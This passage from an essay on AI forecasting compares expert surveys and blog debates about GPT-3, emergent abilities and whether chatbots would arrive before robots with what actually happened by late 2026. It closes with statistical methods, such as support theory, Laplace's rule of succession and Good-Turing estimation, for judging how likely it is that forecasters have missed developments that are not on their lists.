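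Even a measure designed to capture in-context learning would have misled people. The advantage that Olsson and colleagues measured, between the 50th and the 500th token, was about 0.4 in models of very different sizes. A forecaster who tracked it would have concluded that larger models were no better at learning from context than small ones. Few-shot accuracy on TriviaQA, meanwhile, went from 7 to 71 per cent. (Olsson and colleagues warn that a constant gap may hide some progress, because larger models are already better at the 50th token.)

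### Two readers of the same paper

After the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, forecasters no longer had to guess, because the results were public and included dozens of charts by model size. Well-informed readers still disagreed about whether anything important had happened.

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who had spent a lot of time with GPT-2 and ran a bot based on it, wrote a post called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. He considered GPT-3 just a bigger GPT-2. GPT-2 had been an advance, he thought, because it showed people how much a model could improve with size, which everyone already knew by 2020. He agreed that the models were impressive, but he thought he had already seen GPT-2 do most of what the paper described, and that the paper measured these abilities badly.

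He was particularly unimpressed by learning from examples. On SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests, scores barely changed after the first example. He didn't see why anyone would need fifty examples of addition. If the model already knew how to add, one example should be enough to show it what was wanted, and the fiftieth could only rule out absurd possibilities, such as a system just like addition except that "52" means "37". If it was instead working out the rules of addition from the prompt, that would be a kind of general intelligence, and he found it strange that the paper made so little of it. He suggested testing the model on invented kinds of arithmetic to find out which was true.

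The results partly support his view. For two-digit sums, one example raised the largest model's accuracy from 76.9 to 99.6 per cent, and the other forty-nine added almost nothing. For three-digit sums, the other forty-nine helped more, raising accuracy from 65.5 to 80.2 per cent. The punctuation puzzles are harder for him to explain, and he accepted in the comments that puzzles of this kind might be relevant.

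Gwern, who wrote an essay on scaling in response to GPT-3, considered learning from examples its main result. He thought a system that learns new tasks from a prompt was learning how to learn. Larger models did this better, so he expected still larger ones to improve further. His enthusiasm misled at least one reader, who had read his review but not the paper and expected GPT-3 to set a record on SuperGLUE. GPT-3 scored 71.8, against 89.0 for the best system fine-tuned for the benchmark.

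Their disagreement was partly about usefulness. Nostalgebraist worked with these systems professionally, and in his experience, spending a few days preparing training examples for the exact task gave better results than anything he could get without them. That was a sensible judgment for 2020. But he later admitted that he had taken few-shot learning for a demonstration and hadn't realised OpenAI was serious about it as a practical method. OpenAI went on to sell access to a model that customers instructed by writing prompts. He withdrew some of the post's points but still thought it held up well.

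They also disagreed about what the trend implied. Nostalgebraist said he would have expected GPT-3 to do better than smaller models on most tasks but stay well behind models trained for each task. A commenter answered that this was hardly a prediction, because no one could have said beforehand what the curves for particular tasks would look like. This objection seems right, and it applies to the enthusiasts as well.

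Another commenter's reaction is probably more typical of people who had considered the possibility. This reader had heard that scaling would keep working and had given it about a 60 per cent chance, but "didn't quite believe it, deep down", and expected some catch. The paper raised that estimate to 90 per cent, but it raised the reader's estimate of the chance of being within five years of transformative AI only from about 20 to 30 per cent. This reader, at least, had considered the development but hadn't taken it very seriously.

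### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A forecaster in 2020 could also have extrapolated each task separately, using only GPT-3's six smallest versions, which had up to 6.7 billion weights. Suppose the forecaster drew a straight line from the smallest of these to the largest, so that each tenfold increase in size added the same number of points, and extended it to 175 billion weights. For TriviaQA with no examples, the line gives 67 per cent, and the full model scored 64. With 64 examples, the line gives 88 per cent, and the model scored 71. For addition with fifty examples, the line gives 20 per cent, and the model scored 100.

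*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of cases like the last one. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance typically stays close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes, then rises sharply. Some methods also start to help only once models are large enough. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a maths problem didn't help until models had roughly 100 billion weights, so anyone who tried it on a small model would have concluded that it was useless.

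The size threshold for an ability could change. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse, but other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. A forecaster who treated the first threshold as fixed would have expected the ability to appear later than it did.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers measure performance. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all five of its tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump on a chart. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give credit for nearly correct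 answers, the improvement looked much smoother. They also found that small models that had seemed to score zero were often slightly better than that, but the tests had been too short to show it.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. In six of their tasks, they found that the probability small models gave to the right answer improved even while their scores stayed flat, which supports Schaeffer's explanation. But they pointed out that sharp rises also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers, and they thought the scoring didn't explain why the intermediate steps of a problem go from random to good. Schaeffer and his colleagues would answer that multiple-choice scores also hide gradual progress, since they change only when the right option overtakes the others in probability.

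Schaeffer is probably right about many of the charts. This helps forecasters, who can choose a measure that gives partial credit, run enough test questions to detect small improvements, and extrapolate that curve instead. They then have to convert the result back into the score people care about, because a sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong. Small errors in the forecast can grow in the conversion. For a twenty-token answer, a forecast of 95 per cent accuracy per token implies that 36 per cent of answers will be correct, while 99 per cent implies 82 per cent.

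If Wei and colleagues are right, a forecaster should expect each much larger model to do some things that no one had predicted from charts, assign some probability to them, and retest each new model on tasks that earlier ones failed. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Nostalgebraist cited this as a gap that looked unlikely to close, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and no major change of design, then did better than chance.

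Schaeffer's method might have made that one predictable, because the test already existed and someone could have looked at the probabilities behind the scores. But the method works only for abilities that someone has thought to test. By 2018 a few researchers were giving language models tasks as prompts, but hardly anyone was measuring how much a model gained from examples in the prompt, so forecasters had no curve to extend, whatever metric they used.

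## Chatbots before robots: a missing scenario or a wrong order?

Forecasters had little basis for predicting when AI would learn from a prompt, but since 2016 researchers had been estimating when it would do more familiar tasks, such as folding laundry and writing school essays. Those estimates can help show whether everyone expected robots before chatbots, as is commonly claimed, and whether forecasters got the order wrong or left out a scenario.

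### What researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied in May and June 2016. The survey included questions about when each of 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Each person saw only some of the tasks, so a few of the dates are based on fewer than 30 answers.

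Depending on the form of the question, people gave either the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of success, or the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. The table shows the results for three physical tasks and four that involve writing text or code.

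| Task | Kind | Median wait (years) | Expected around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Physical | 5.6 | 2022 |
| Answer factoid questions | Language | 7.2 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python code | Language | 8.2 | 2024 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Physical | 8.4 | 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay | Language | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | Language | 9.8 | 2026 |
| Win a 5 km race on two legs | Physical | 11.8 | 2028 |

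Most of the tasks had demanding definitions. The laundry robot had to fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee, and the running robot had to beat the fastest human runners in a race through city streets. The essay had to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. For both kinds of question, the machine could search the internet but had to answer better than an expert who could also search it.

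Three physical tasks and four language tasks make 12 pairs, and respondents expected the physical task to come first in 6 of them. They expected laundry folding to come before all four language tasks, LEGO assembly to come before the essay and the open-ended answers, and the race to come after everything else.

Scott Alexander later graded the survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He judged that AI could write the Python code in 2021, answer both kinds of question in 2022 and write the essay in 2023. By then AI had managed none of the physical tasks, so the language task had come first in all 12 pairs.

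Respondents got half the pairs right, which is no better than chance but much better than if everyone had expected robots first. Four of the six mistakes involve laundry, so a researcher who was more pessimistic about towels and shirts would have had most of the order right.

The count depends on which tasks are included. Respondents thought AI would need 33.8 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. Adding the Putnam to the language tasks would put the physical task first in 9 of 15 pairs. The survey answers about whole jobs fit the popular story even better. Depending on where they had studied, respondents expected it to take 10 to 13 years to automate truck driving, 31 to 46 years for surgery, and 80 to 124 years for AI research, which people do almost entirely at a computer.

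### How good were the dates?

The most careful scoring of the survey is by Levermore (2023), who checked all 32 tasks in February 2023. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of them, and he estimated from the answers that the experts had expected about 9. To score the individual forecasts he used the Brier score,

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability given to task i, oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of tasks. Lower is better, and somebody who says 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they knew which areas would progress fastest.

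The comparison with shuffled dates probably makes the experts look better than they were. A forecaster with no idea which tasks were easier could have given each of the 32 the same 28 per cent chance, which adds up to the 9 successes the experts expected. With 10 actual successes, that forecaster would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts, so most of their good score came from getting the total right. Levermore usually rounded the experts' probabilities down, which put them at some disadvantage, and he shuffled the dates only once. His impression was that AI had moved faster than they expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

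The task that respondents expected soonest, in three years, was beating the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds. AI still hadn't done it when Alexander graded the list. So relative to language, people overrated both robots and the sort of system that was doing well on Atari games at the time.

Alexander was at first much more impressed by the experts' forecasts than Levermore was. He was amazed that in 2016 they had said AI would probably be writing history essays in 2023, which he called "exactly right". Levermore marked the essay as not yet achieved. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because Levermore counted only what labs had shown publicly and wrote two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, while Alexander wrote after the release. On Levermore's grading, the language task had come first in nine of the twelve pairs by February 2023, and the three pairs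 that included the essay were still undecided.

The survey also supports a later date than 2023. The 2023 date comes from respondents who were asked in which year the chance would reach 50 per cent, and their median answer was 7 years away. When Grace and colleagues included respondents who had been asked for probabilities instead, the median rose to 9.6 years, or 2026. Measured against the combined date, the essay milestone was reached about three years early.

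The wording affects the ordering test too. With only the answers that Levermore scored, the forecasts are 5.5 years for laundry, 10 each for LEGO and the race, 5 for factoid questions, 7 for the essay, and 10 each for the other two language tasks. The physical task comes first in only 3 of the 12 pairs, the language task in 5, and 4 are ties. From these numbers, a planner in 2016 would have had little reason to prepare for either robots or essays first.

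### Asking the same questions again

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and a mostly new group of researchers. About three months after it closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The judges Alexander relied on ruled that ChatGPT had met five more of the milestones, including answering open-ended questions well and explaining the moves in a computer game. The new respondents had predicted that these five were 4 to 10 years away.

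They also gave future dates for things AI had already done. The program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, and the judges agreed that this met the poker milestone, but in 2022 respondents expected it in 2027. Some may have assumed that a question about the future couldn't concern something in the past, but that doesn't explain their answers on the five ChatGPT milestones. Respondents also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. Alexander put the correlation between the expected and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2.

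His explanation is that people without a detailed model of the problem give an answer that sounds reasonable. For something hard but not hopeless, that answer is five or ten years, whether they are asked in 2016 or in 2022. Over those six years, the typical predicted date moved three years later, about half the shift we would see if people always predicted the same wait. If he's right, some of the 2016 forecasts for language were accurate because five or ten years happened to be about the right wait.

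Forecasters did respond to news, at least sometimes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 296 researchers, mostly in late 2019, when BERT and GPT-2 were new. The researchers' median date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller was 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 answers, and Zhang and colleagues thought advances in transformers might be the reason. The size of the change depends on method, since Grace's way of combining the 2016 answers had given 2049. The 2019 researchers had also become more optimistic about robots assembling LEGO, so they weren't simply moving language tasks ahead of robotics.

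*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, when everyone in the field had seen ChatGPT. It covered the same 32 tasks and some new ones. Dates for 21 of the old tasks moved earlier, but the average change was only one year. Among the new tasks, respondents expected AI to build a working payment site by 2028 and to wire a new house around 2040. They now expected some physical work to come late, but they still overestimated how long mathematics would take. They gave 27 years for an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind, and OpenAI published a solution to a problem of that kind about three years after the survey.

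Respondents to the 2023 survey also gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every *occupation* at 2116. These should be nearly the same thing. Grace and her colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that "occupation" makes people think of physical work and "task" doesn't. If so, many people who gave dates for human-level AI may have been picturing AI that does desk work, without saying so.

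### Creativity and Moravec's paradox

Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, had the order wrong in 2014, when he was president of the startup fund Y Combinator. He told a Wall Street Journal conference that a computer doctor would be better with numbers, but that computers were "nowhere near" being any good at cases that need judgement, creativity or empathy. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) reports that when he returned to the conference nine years later, he said creativity had been easier for AI than people thought. He recalled a prevailing belief in 2014 that AI would do robotic and technical jobs well but would never be a great creative thinker, and said he certainly wouldn't have predicted GPT-4 ten years earlier.

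He had changed his mind before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 he forecast that work done at a computer would get cheaper before physical work. By then GPT-3 was a year old and his own company was selling access to it, so the forecast was more a sensible reading of the evidence than foresight.

But there was a much older reason to expect something like this order. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) illustrates the paradox with board games. A computer that could beat the world chess champion needed a person to move the pieces, and so did AlphaGo twenty years later. Language models can now solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't write down the answer with a pencil.

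The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people have to work at it. A researcher who accepted this explanation in 2016 should have been suspicious of forecasts that put laundry 5.6 years away and the Putnam 33.8 years away.

Moravec's paradox is less helpful for language. Small children learn to talk without lessons, much as they learn to walk, so someone could reasonably have expected conversation, like laundry, to be hard for machines. Altman's 2014 view of empathy fits that reading quite well. The paradox gave people a reason to expect machines to do mathematics before housework, but less reason to expect a chatbot that could console someone about a sick relative.

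Training data probably explains more of what happened. People had already put an enormous amount of writing on the internet, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Nobody had recorded physical movements, such as folding a shirt, on a comparable scale. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) describes Open X-Embodiment, a project that pools data from 22 types of robot and has gathered a little over a million recorded movements. Movements and tokens can't be compared directly, but a million examples is small by the standards of language models.

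### Why ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI

A forecast can be right about what AI will be able to do and still misjudge how many people will use it. OpenAI knew what its models could do in November 2022 but underestimated the demand for them. According to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes, some employees started a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users within five days.

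Altman introduced ChatGPT as an early demo and "very much a research release", though he also thought language interfaces were going to be a big deal. A few months after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (Willison, 2025). Employees had been using similar models for a long time, so they probably saw ChatGPT as a modest improvement. Most of the public had never had a sensible conversation with a computer before.

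OpenAI later made the opposite mistake when it hoped to reach a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 (Palazzolo and Woo, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*). DoNews reported 900 million in February 2026, and ChatGPT only neared a billion in late July. Growth then picked up again. In early November an OpenAI executive put the figure at 1.2 billion, and IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported that 200 million of those users had arrived in two months. Even with the delay, ChatGPT reached a billion in less than four years, compared with eight and a half for Facebook (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*).

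Kokotajlo had foreseen hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, so people could imagine growth on this scale. It is also fairly easy to explain, because a new user needs only a phone or computer, which most already own, and can start within a minute. OpenAI has to pay for more computing power as use grows, but it doesn't have to deliver anything to users' homes, and it can improve the model for everyone at once.

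A robot maker has to build, ship and repair each machine. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that about 16,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, and more than 38,000 so far this year. For each of those 38,000 robots, ChatGPT gained more than 5,000 weekly users in two months. That ratio exaggerates the difference in economic importance, though not in speed, because a robot that works all day matters more to the economy than someone who asks a chatbot one question a week.

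Skills don't transfer easily between robots either. The Conversation points out that a fixed machine with overhead cameras and special grippers can reach forward without falling over, while a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to do the same. Data from one robot about where a shirt's shoulders are can help the other, but each still has to learn the movements for its own body. So even if a lab had solved laundry folding in 2022, as the respondents of 2016 expected, far fewer people would have noticed by the end of that year.

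### What robots can do in late 2026

Robots have improved a great deal since Alexander graded the survey, most obviously at running. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026) reports that a humanoid won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in April 2026, running it faster than any person has. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* describes the robot as self-navigating. It finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, a pace that would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, which no human has done. Nobody staged the exact race in the survey, but the task is about feasibility, so the robot very likely met it, which respondents had expected to happen in 2028.

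The robot race, which they expected last of the seven tasks, therefore happened about two years early. They expected laundry first, but robots still can't quite do it almost five years after the forecast date.

Robots are close to meeting the survey's standard for folding laundry, though. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reports that a machine from the French startup Gobano Robotics folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours, with a 99.5 per cent success rate and 68 per cent of a human worker's output. That machine handles only towels, while Memo, a home robot from the company Sunday, folds nine kinds of garment. According to company figures published by humanoid.guide, Memo succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts in homes it had never seen. Its median time was 2 minutes and 13 seconds per fold, and a shop employee could probably fold several shirts in that time.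 Neither machine has both the quality and the speed that the survey asked for.

Other jobs show the same mixture. A humanoid from Figure AI nearly matched a human intern at the repetitive task of sorting parcels, handling 12,732 in ten hours to the intern's 12,924, according to humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*. In laundromats, robots running Physical Intelligence's models fold clothes for customers, but remote specialists still step in to get some folds right. LG and Weave Robotics sell humanoids for the home at several thousand dollars each, and *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a cleaning service. No robot yet reliably does the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing.

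People can now be too pessimistic about robots as well. A roboticist named Holson proposed 15 household challenges, such as hanging up a buttoned shirt and opening a door with a key, and expected robots to need years to do them. Within months, Scientific American reported, a robot from Physical Intelligence had done 11. If progress continues like this, chatbots will have arrived perhaps five years before laundry robots, which is a long time in AI but a short time for a school or a factory to plan around.

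### Several milestones at once

For individual tasks, the surveys made mistakes in order and timing. The 2016 list included laundry, essays, Python code and robot races, and respondents dated each within six years of when it happened or now looks likely to happen. A planner could have corrected the list by moving the language tasks earlier and laundry later.

But survey respondents forecast each task separately. ChatGPT met five milestones in the same week, though respondents had spread them over six years. Suppose each of five tasks has a 5 per cent chance of becoming feasible in the next year. If five unrelated projects are working on them, the chance that all five succeed that year is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If one system will do either all of them or none, the chance is 5 per cent. The dates for the individual tasks are the same in both cases, so a planner could not have used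 them to work out which case to expect, however carefully respondents had estimated them.

This also affects how harshly to judge the respondents. In 2022, eight milestones arrived before the dates by which respondents had given them even a 10 per cent chance of arriving. If one kind of system was responsible for most of these, the respondents made something closer to one large mistake than eight separate ones. The good results of 2016 also count for less, since several of the correct forecasts may have come true because of a single development that the respondents weren't asked about.

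The 2016 survey asked about general ability only in its most extreme form, machines that could do *every* task better and more cheaply than people. ChatGPT fell in the large gap between that and the 32 separate tasks. It could write an essay, fix a program and answer a question about home insurance, some well and some badly, but it was nowhere near doing every job.

Respondents may have thought about such a system without getting a chance to say so. By 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus had a question about a single AI that could pass a school exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. According to Alexander, forecasters there started out expecting it in 2055 and moved to 2033 after GPT-3. They anticipated a general system but expected it much too late. Their system also had to play video games, so even this question doesn't describe a chatbot very closely.

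Forecasters therefore did put robots and chatbots in the wrong order, but the error was smaller than people usually remember. It mattered more that the surveys planners were most likely to consult left out a single system, good at language, that would do many jobs at once. Someone planning from the 2016 dates could have expected separate products for factoid answers, Python code, essays and open-ended questions to arrive over about two and a half years, with some time to adjust to each. Instead, pupils, programmers and people with questions about their insurance all started using the same website within a few months.

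## What past misses imply about possibilities not on the list

The 2016 survey left out anything like ChatGPT, which suggests that newer scenario sets have gaps too. Planners therefore need to estimate how much probability to reserve for developments those sets omit. Most people intuitively reserve too little. Statistics can produce a better estimate, but only if someone chooses and sorts the past cases carefully.

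### Out of sight, out of mind

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. It used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes. The failure was a car that wouldn't start, and the full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one labelled "All Other Problems".

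One group of students saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees missing three of the six named branches and were told that the categories probably didn't cover everything. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. If those who saw the incomplete trees had allowed for the missing branches, their estimate for "other" would have exceeded the first group's by the share that group gave those branches. The table gives the average estimates for "other", in per cent.

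| Group and missing branches | Full tree | Pruned tree | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

Most of the missing probability went to the remaining branches. In the first pruned tree, for example, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent.

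The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing probability into "other", while students with the same tree moved only 16 per cent. The groups were small, with 13 to 29 people in all but one. The test shows only that the answers were inconsistent, since nobody checked why real cars fail to start.

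In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. If scenario sets work the same way, leaving out a danger could make AI as a whole seem safer. Experience doesn't necessarily help. Slovic and colleagues cite a study of flood plains by Robert Kates, who found that managers tended to prepare for floods no larger than the largest recent one.

### Support theory

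The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained results like these in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write s(A) for the support a person sees for description A. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is

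P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A vague description usually gets less support than its parts would get if somebody spelled them out. With four possibilities, A to D, the support for "not A" is

s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D))

where w is between 0 and 1. Suppose all four have a support of 1, and w is 0.5. Someone who judges A alone will give it 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 per cent, when it should get 25. Judging each of the four in turn gives a total of 160 per cent.

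Koehler and colleagues asked 115 people at Stanford to estimate the probability that a student's main subject was each of economics, political science, psychology and sociology. Only 7 of them gave probabilities that added up to 100 per cent or less. The data also fitted a model in which people give less weight to the alternatives as support for the possibility they are judging rises. A planner with a very convincing favourite scenario is therefore especially likely to neglect the alternatives.

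Doctors make the same mistake of giving possibilities less probability when they are not named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them judged two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 per cent on average. The others saw three more diagnoses by name, including appendicitis, and gave those three and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* reports a similar effect among lawyers, who gave more probability to outcomes described in more detail.

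The doctors might have assumed that whoever wrote the question had listed the most likely diagnoses. Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this explains everything. In another of their tests, expert physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes for the same heart patient, and the average probabilities still added up to 164 per cent. But readers of official AI scenarios probably assume that the experts listed everything important, so those experts should say how much they think is missing.

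Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. A planner could divide "something else" into a new training method, a new source of data and a use that no company is selling yet. This would probably raise the total probability, but under support theory the higher number is not necessarily more accurate. In the heart-patient test, every group's estimate for the outcome it was judging was higher than published rates. Writing possibilities out in full, as Kokotajlo does, carries a similar risk, because the detail alone may make them look more likely.

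### Three misses out of three

A record of past misses gives planners something to check their intuition against. The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts by treating every miss rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After k misses in n cases, it puts the chance that the next case is a miss at

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If forecasters missed language models, in-context learning and the arrival of chatbots before robots, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 4/5 chance that they will miss the next development too. But people discuss these three cases because they were surprising. Anyone who looks for surprises will find three misses out of three, whether forecasters usually miss one development in ten or nine in ten. The three misses therefore shouldn't move the estimate from 1/2, which comes entirely from the rule's starting assumption.

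To count misses fairly, someone has to choose the developments without considering what forecasters expected. A panel could take twenty from annual reviews of AI and only then check whether earlier scenario sets contained them. If 6 of the 20 were missing, to use invented numbers, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that the next development is also missing at 7/22, or about 0.32. Twenty cases is very few, so this estimate is imprecise. Under the rule's starting assumption that all rates are equally likely, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is between 15 and 52 per cent.

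The existing scorecards for the 2016 survey and Kokotajlo's story can't show how many developments the forecasts left out, because both scorecards started from what forecasters had written down.

The rule also assumes that each development has the same chance of being a miss and that one miss doesn't make another more likely. AI developments often share a cause, as when ChatGPT met five of the survey's milestones at once. Suppose the 20 hypothetical developments came from five systems, and one system accounted for all six misses. With one miss in five, the rule gives 2/7, or about 0.29. The estimate hardly changes, but the range widens to 4 to 64 per cent. Nuclear engineers have also made the mistake of assuming independence. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

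Planners revise their scenarios after a surprise, so the miss rate of the old set may not apply to the new one. The new rate may be lower if planners learned from the miss, or higher if AI is changing faster than before.

### Types seen only once

Another method works from the number of types that have turned up exactly once. Alan Turing and Irving Good developed it while breaking codes at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), biologists now use the same kind of estimate to decide how many more genomes they need to sequence. *Non-Bayesian Parametric Missing-Mass Estimation* (2021) lists it alongside Laplace's approach as a practical way to estimate the probability of things nobody has seen yet. The Good-Turing estimate is

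chance that the next one is of a new type ≈ m₁ / n

where m₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 developments include 6 language models, 5 image generators, 4 game-playing programs and 5 that are each the only one of their type. The estimate is 5/20, or 25 per cent. To see why this makes sense, remove one development and check whether the other nineteen include anything of the same type. For 5 of the 20 they don't, so each of those would have been new if it had come last.

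As *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) explains, the method makes no assumption about how common the different types are. But the cases must be independent draws from a fixed mixture of types. Even then, *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error can be as high as about 0.61/n for n cases, which means a typical error of about 17 percentage points with 20 cases.

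*On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) gives a new proof that no method can learn the probability of unseen types without some assumption about how common the different types are. The limit applies to relative error, so it matters most when the probability is small. Without such an assumption, a planner might learn that new types are a minority of developments, but could not reliably tell a 1 per cent chance of one from a 3 per cent chance.

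AI doesn't meet the method's conditions. Companies copy what works, and each new chatbot adds another case of a familiar type, which lowers the estimate without showing that researchers have run out of new ideas. The mix of types also changes over time, since nobody could have built GPT-3 with the methods and computers of 2000. The method also ignores dates, so five one-off developments count the same whether they all came early or all came last year.

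A new type of development may still appear in the scenarios, because scenario sets include things that have never happened, such as an AI takeover. If the scenarios had covered three in five of the new types, only 10 per cent of developments, instead of 25, would be both new and unlisted.

### Coarser descriptions give lower estimates

Both methods require somebody to decide when two descriptions refer to the same thing. The table shows both methods applied to one invented set of 20 developments, described at three levels of detail.

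| Level of detail | Example of an entry | Missing from the scenarios | Rule of succession | Types seen once | Good-Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | A text predictor that learns tasks from its prompt | 11 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Medium | A chatbot that does many jobs | 6 | 0.32 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Coarse | Software that handles language | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Coarse descriptions may be enough for an electricity company that mainly needs to know how much power data centres will use, but not for an exam board. The two could look at the same record of past misses and reasonably assign very different probabilities to possibilities not on the list.

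Anyone counting past misses should first decide how closely a forecast must match a development to count as anticipating it. Otherwise critics can raise the count by describing a surprise very precisely, and defenders can lower it by reading the old entries broadly, as in the argument over Bostrom's oracle.

### Unconceived alternatives in science

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar problem. Scientists often rule out every theory but one and accept the one that's left, which works only if the true theory was among those they considered. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, cite the physicist Pierre Duhem on the old dispute over whether light was made of particles or waves. In 1906 Duhem asked whether it might be something else.

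In a book published a century later, the philosopher Kyle Stanford used history to support this worry. He argued that scientists had repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted the evidence they had, and that later scientists accepted some of these alternatives. He concluded that today's scientists are probably missing some too. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes his explanation that human faculties are "not well-suited to exhausting" the possibilities.

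The argument seems to apply to AI fairly easily. A planner in 2014 who rejected the oracle, the genie and the tool, and so prepared for an agent, was also assuming the list was complete.

One reply is that Stanford generalises from a poorly chosen group of cases. *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025) describes his argument as an induction over every science and every period, and a failure rate from such a mixed group may not apply to any particular field today. AI planners have the same difficulty, because they could count surprises in AI since 2010, in AI since the 1950s or in all new technologies, and there is no reason to expect the same rate from each.

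*Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) argues that the strength of Stanford's argument depends on the status of the alternatives that scientists failed to conceive. In AI, a few people thought of scaling up text predictors before GPT-3, so that case is weak evidence about the limits of human imagination.

Another reply is that scientists today should overlook less, because there are far more of them and they have better instruments. This seems reasonable for physics, where people have been studying the same light for centuries. It's weaker for AI, because researchers build the things that forecasters are trying to list, so a larger field creates more possibilities as well as considering more.

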